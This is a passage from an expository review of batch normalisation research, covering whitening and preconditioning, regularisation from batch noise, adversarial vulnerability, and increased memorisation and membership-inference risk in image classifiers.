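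Amari and colleagues proved general versions of these results for large n and d. Among a broad class of preconditioners, Σ⁻¹ gives the smallest error from label noise, equal to the noise variance divided by d/n − 1. With twice as many features as examples, this error equals the noise variance. Preconditioning can also help when the model cannot represent the target exactly, because the mismatch acts much like extra noise. Without noise, ordinary gradient descent is better if the true weights are about equally large in all directions, and preconditioning is better if they are concentrated in low-variance directions.

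The best preconditioner often lies between I, which gives ordinary gradient descent, and Σ⁻¹. The error from noise falls as the preconditioner moves from I towards Σ⁻¹, but the error in recovering the true weights can rise. Early stopping also reduces the effect of noise, so ordinary gradient descent with early stopping can be the better choice even where preconditioning would generalise better at the end of training.

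The same pattern appeared in small neural networks trained to imitate other networks on images. Amari and colleagues estimated the preconditioner from up to 100,000 unlabelled images. As they added noise to the labels, ordinary gradient descent got worse faster than preconditioned gradient descent. Preconditioning also gained an advantage when the network being imitated was more complex than its imitator. When they estimated the preconditioner from fewer images, the results of preconditioning became more like those of ordinary gradient descent.

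The two papers appeared at about the same time, and their results are largely compatible. The image experiments by Wadia and colleagues used correct labels, and much of what distinguishes natural images probably lies in high-variance directions. Under those conditions, the theory of Amari and colleagues also predicts that whitening will harm generalisation.

### Does the harm carry over to batch normalisation?

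Wadia and colleagues left open how much information about the data BN destroys, but it probably destroys much less than whitening does. For 3,072 features, standardisation fixes 3,072 variances, while whitening fixes all 4.7 million variances and covariances. BN is also usually applied after the first layer's weights, so it leaves the inputs and their Gram matrix K unchanged.

The wide residual networks provide some direct evidence. Each of their residual blocks contains two BN layers, yet whitening the images still reduced accuracy. It could not have done so if BN had already made the same information unusable.

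BN also preserves some of the order in which training learns different directions. For a single neuron with BN, the original covariance Σ still determines how quickly the weight vector rotates, so training tends to learn high-variance directions first. Early stopping can therefore filter out some noise, as it can on unwhitened data.

BN is more like whitening in the solutions it favours. Weight decay on γ pushes a linear unit with BN towards functions whose output varies little, and Amari and colleagues found the same tendency in the preconditioned solution. Their results suggest that this tendency would help when labels are noisy and harm generalisation when the signal lies in high-variance directions. But their theorem covers linear models, so it is only a rough guide to deep networks with BN.

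Deep random networks with BN also make different examples nearly orthogonal, much as whitening does when there are few examples. If only the last layers were trained, they would have little similarity between examples to generalise from. Ordinary training also changes the earlier layers, which can make related examples similar again.

Adding more decorrelation than BN provides does not necessarily harm generalisation either, since whitening layers slightly raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

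### Noise from batch statistics

BN can also improve generalisation through the random variation in its mini-batch statistics, an effect that doesn't depend on whitening. Luo and colleagues predicted that this noise acts like a penalty on γ² that weakens as batches get larger, and they ran several tests of this prediction.

Estimating the means and variances from 10,000 training images removed most of the noise in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With the predicted penalty on γ added in place of that noise, the network did better than one with ordinary BN and batches of 128. With ordinary BN, increasing the batch size to 1,024 lowered accuracy and widened the gap between training and validation loss. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off some activations, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

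Changing the batch size also changes the noise in the gradient and the number of steps per pass over the data, so comparing batch sizes does not isolate the effect of BN's own noise. An experiment by Luo and colleagues isolates it better. They trained a network with BN until its weights hardly changed, folded BN into the weights, and continued training without it at a small learning rate. The network initially computed the same function as before, but without BN's noise it began to overfit, with its training loss falling and its validation loss rising.

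A linear model trained on noisy labels without regularisation has an extremely large error when the number of examples is close to the number of features, because it fits the noise. BN with batches of 32 largely prevented this, and its error matched that of weight normalisation with the predicted penalty of 1/64 on γ². A penalty of 0.25, equal to the variance of the label noise, worked better still, so BN's noise provided useful regularisation but less than the optimal amount.

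Applying weight decay directly to γ and β doesn't always help. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) finds that it is effective only if some path from the layer to the output avoids further normalisation, as in ResNets. Even then, it helps only when the model is overfitting. It made no difference on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, where a ResNet-18 was already 98.79% accurate.

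### Vulnerability to small changes in the input

Accuracy on ordinary test images does not show how a network handles slightly altered ones. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without BN on images with random noise and on adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to cause a mistake. The attack they used repeatedly adjusts each pixel's value in the direction that increases the loss, within a fixed limit.

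The table shows accuracy in percent, with the figure without BN first and the figure with BN second. For ImageNet it is top-5 accuracy.

| Network and data | Clean images | Random noise | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8, SVHN | 92.6 / 94.5 | 83.6 / 78.1 | 27.1 / 10 |
| VGG-8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9 / 88.7 | 79 / 73 | 52.9 / 35.7 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 / 95.9 | 69 / 58 | 20.3 / 14.9 |
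| VGG-16, ImageNet | 90.4 / 91.5 | 60.7 / 65.4 | 32.8 / 22.0 |

The wide ResNet "without BN" still had one BN layer, before its output. In all four comparisons, BN raised accuracy on clean images and lowered it on adversarial ones. Its effect on random noise was less consistent, since it helped VGG-16 on ImageNet. Across 19 common types of image corruption on CIFAR-10, BN raised the average error by only about 2 percentage points. Most of that increase came from the noise corruptions, and for many of the others the difference was within the margin of error.

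Galloway and colleagues trained the networks with BN on CIFAR-10 at ten times the original learning rate and for longer, but these networks were still less robust than networks of the same depth without BN.

Weight decay increased accuracy on adversarial images, whereas BN reduced it. On handwritten digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, weight decay raised a small network's adversarial accuracy from 53.2% to 87.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 98.2% to 97.6%. Adding BN to the network with weight decay reduced adversarial accuracy to 66.2%. BN may weaken the protection from weight decay because it cancels the effect of weight length in the layers it follows.

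Galloway and colleagues propose that BN loses the information in each layer's means and variances, and so distorts the distances between inputs. This may matter in training, when the batch statistics vary. But a network without BN could compute the same function at inference, so the vulnerability must come from the functions that networks learn when trained with BN.

These functions might be fragile partly because of whitening. BN makes a unit especially sensitive when its weights point in a direction where the data barely vary, and an attack could exploit this with a small change along that direction. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

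Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, offer a related explanation. Their experiments indicate that BN makes networks rely more on non-robust features, which help classify ordinary images but are easily changed by an attack. They also find that networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later, so faster training with BN could contribute to the shift.

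Other work suggests the vulnerability can be reduced without removing BN. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) links the vulnerability to the way adversarial images disturb BN's estimates of the mean and variance, and proposes a modified layer. It cites earlier work that got strong results by training with separate BN layers for clean and adversarial images.

In *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) fine-tuned only the BN layers of a network with fragile features, using adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, this produced moderate robustness, whereas training only the BN layers of a randomly initialised network did not. Fragile features can therefore support a fairly robust classifier if their scales and shifts are chosen for that purpose.

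### Memorising unusual examples

A network can also fit individual training examples that follow no general pattern, such as images with the wrong label. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks*, Doan, Gu and Alouani (2026) studied this in five convolutional architectures, including LeNet and three ResNets, on four image datasets. They gave 5% to 30% of the training images random wrong labels and measured how many of these labels each network learned. They trained for 200 epochs with a batch size of 256, without dropout or data augmentation, and averaged the results over five runs.

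Networks with batch normalisation (BN) memorised more of the wrong labels than networks without it in every setting. For ResNet-50 on handwritten digits, the difference ranged from 3% to 29%, depending on the share of wrong labels. At ten times the learning rate, BN still increased memorisation in 18 of 20 cases.

BN speeds up training, so the networks without it might have memorised less because they were at an earlier stage. Doan and colleagues therefore compared networks after the same number of steps, at the same test loss, and at the same accuracy on clean data. Those with BN still tended to memorise more. Training speed is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, though networks matched on one measure at a time may still differ in other ways.

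Memorisation can threaten privacy by revealing whose data a model was trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training set. Doan and colleagues used a strong attack that involves training 32 similar models for comparison. They measured its success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a random example from the training set above a random example from outside it.

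| CIFAR-10 training data | Increase in AUC with BN |
|---|---|
| No added outliers | at least 1% |
| 1% of images from another data set | at least 3% |
| 5% of images from another data set | at least 4% |
| 1% or 5% wrong labels | around 5% |

The difference remained when they compared networks with the same accuracy on clean images.

They explain the effect through the ratio γ/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a unit's pre-activations in the batch. Suppose the network has learned every example in a batch of B except one outlier, whose pre-activation lies t standard deviations from the mean. If the outlier's input is nearly orthogonal to the others, and their influence on the step is negligible, BN multiplies the progress of one gradient step on it by

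(γ/σ)² × (1 − (1 + t²)/B)²

For B = 256, t = 5 and γ/σ = 2, the factor is 3.2. An outlier that the network has not yet learned also increases γ, by an amount proportional to |t|, but has little effect on σ, which depends mostly on the typical examples. As γ grows, the network fits the outlier faster.

This formula does not explain why outliers would benefit more than other examples. At t = 0, the factor is about 4.0, so a typical example that the network has not yet learned would gain slightly more than an outlier. A larger γ speeds up learning for both. Outliers may benefit most in practice because they are often the only examples left to learn late in training.

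The ratio γ/σ is also an imperfect measure, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge. Doubling a unit's incoming weights doubles σ and halves the ratio without changing the network's function. They still found that penalising the ratio in LeNet reduced the share of memorised wrong labels from 100% to nearly zero in most cases, while accuracy on correctly labelled images stayed close to 100%. The penalty also protected against membership inference better than removing BN did. Since larger weight vectors change direction more slowly during training, part of this benefit might come from slower learning.

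Group, instance and layer normalisation also increased memorisation in ResNets, so the effect is not specific to BN. When 5% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, a vision transformer learned 99.9% of the wrong labels with layer normalisation and 21.2% without it. These layers don't standardise each feature over the batch, so whitening cannot be the common cause, and easier optimisation is a more likely one.

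Different baselines may explain why the memorisation results seem to conflict with the finding that BN's noise reduces overfitting. Luo and colleagues mainly compared noisy normalisation with less noisy normalisation, whereas Doan and colleagues compared normalisation with no normalisation. With batches of 256, the part of the penalty on γ² that comes from noise in the mean is at most 0.002. Normalisation makes it easier to fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones, and such weak regularisation may not offset this.
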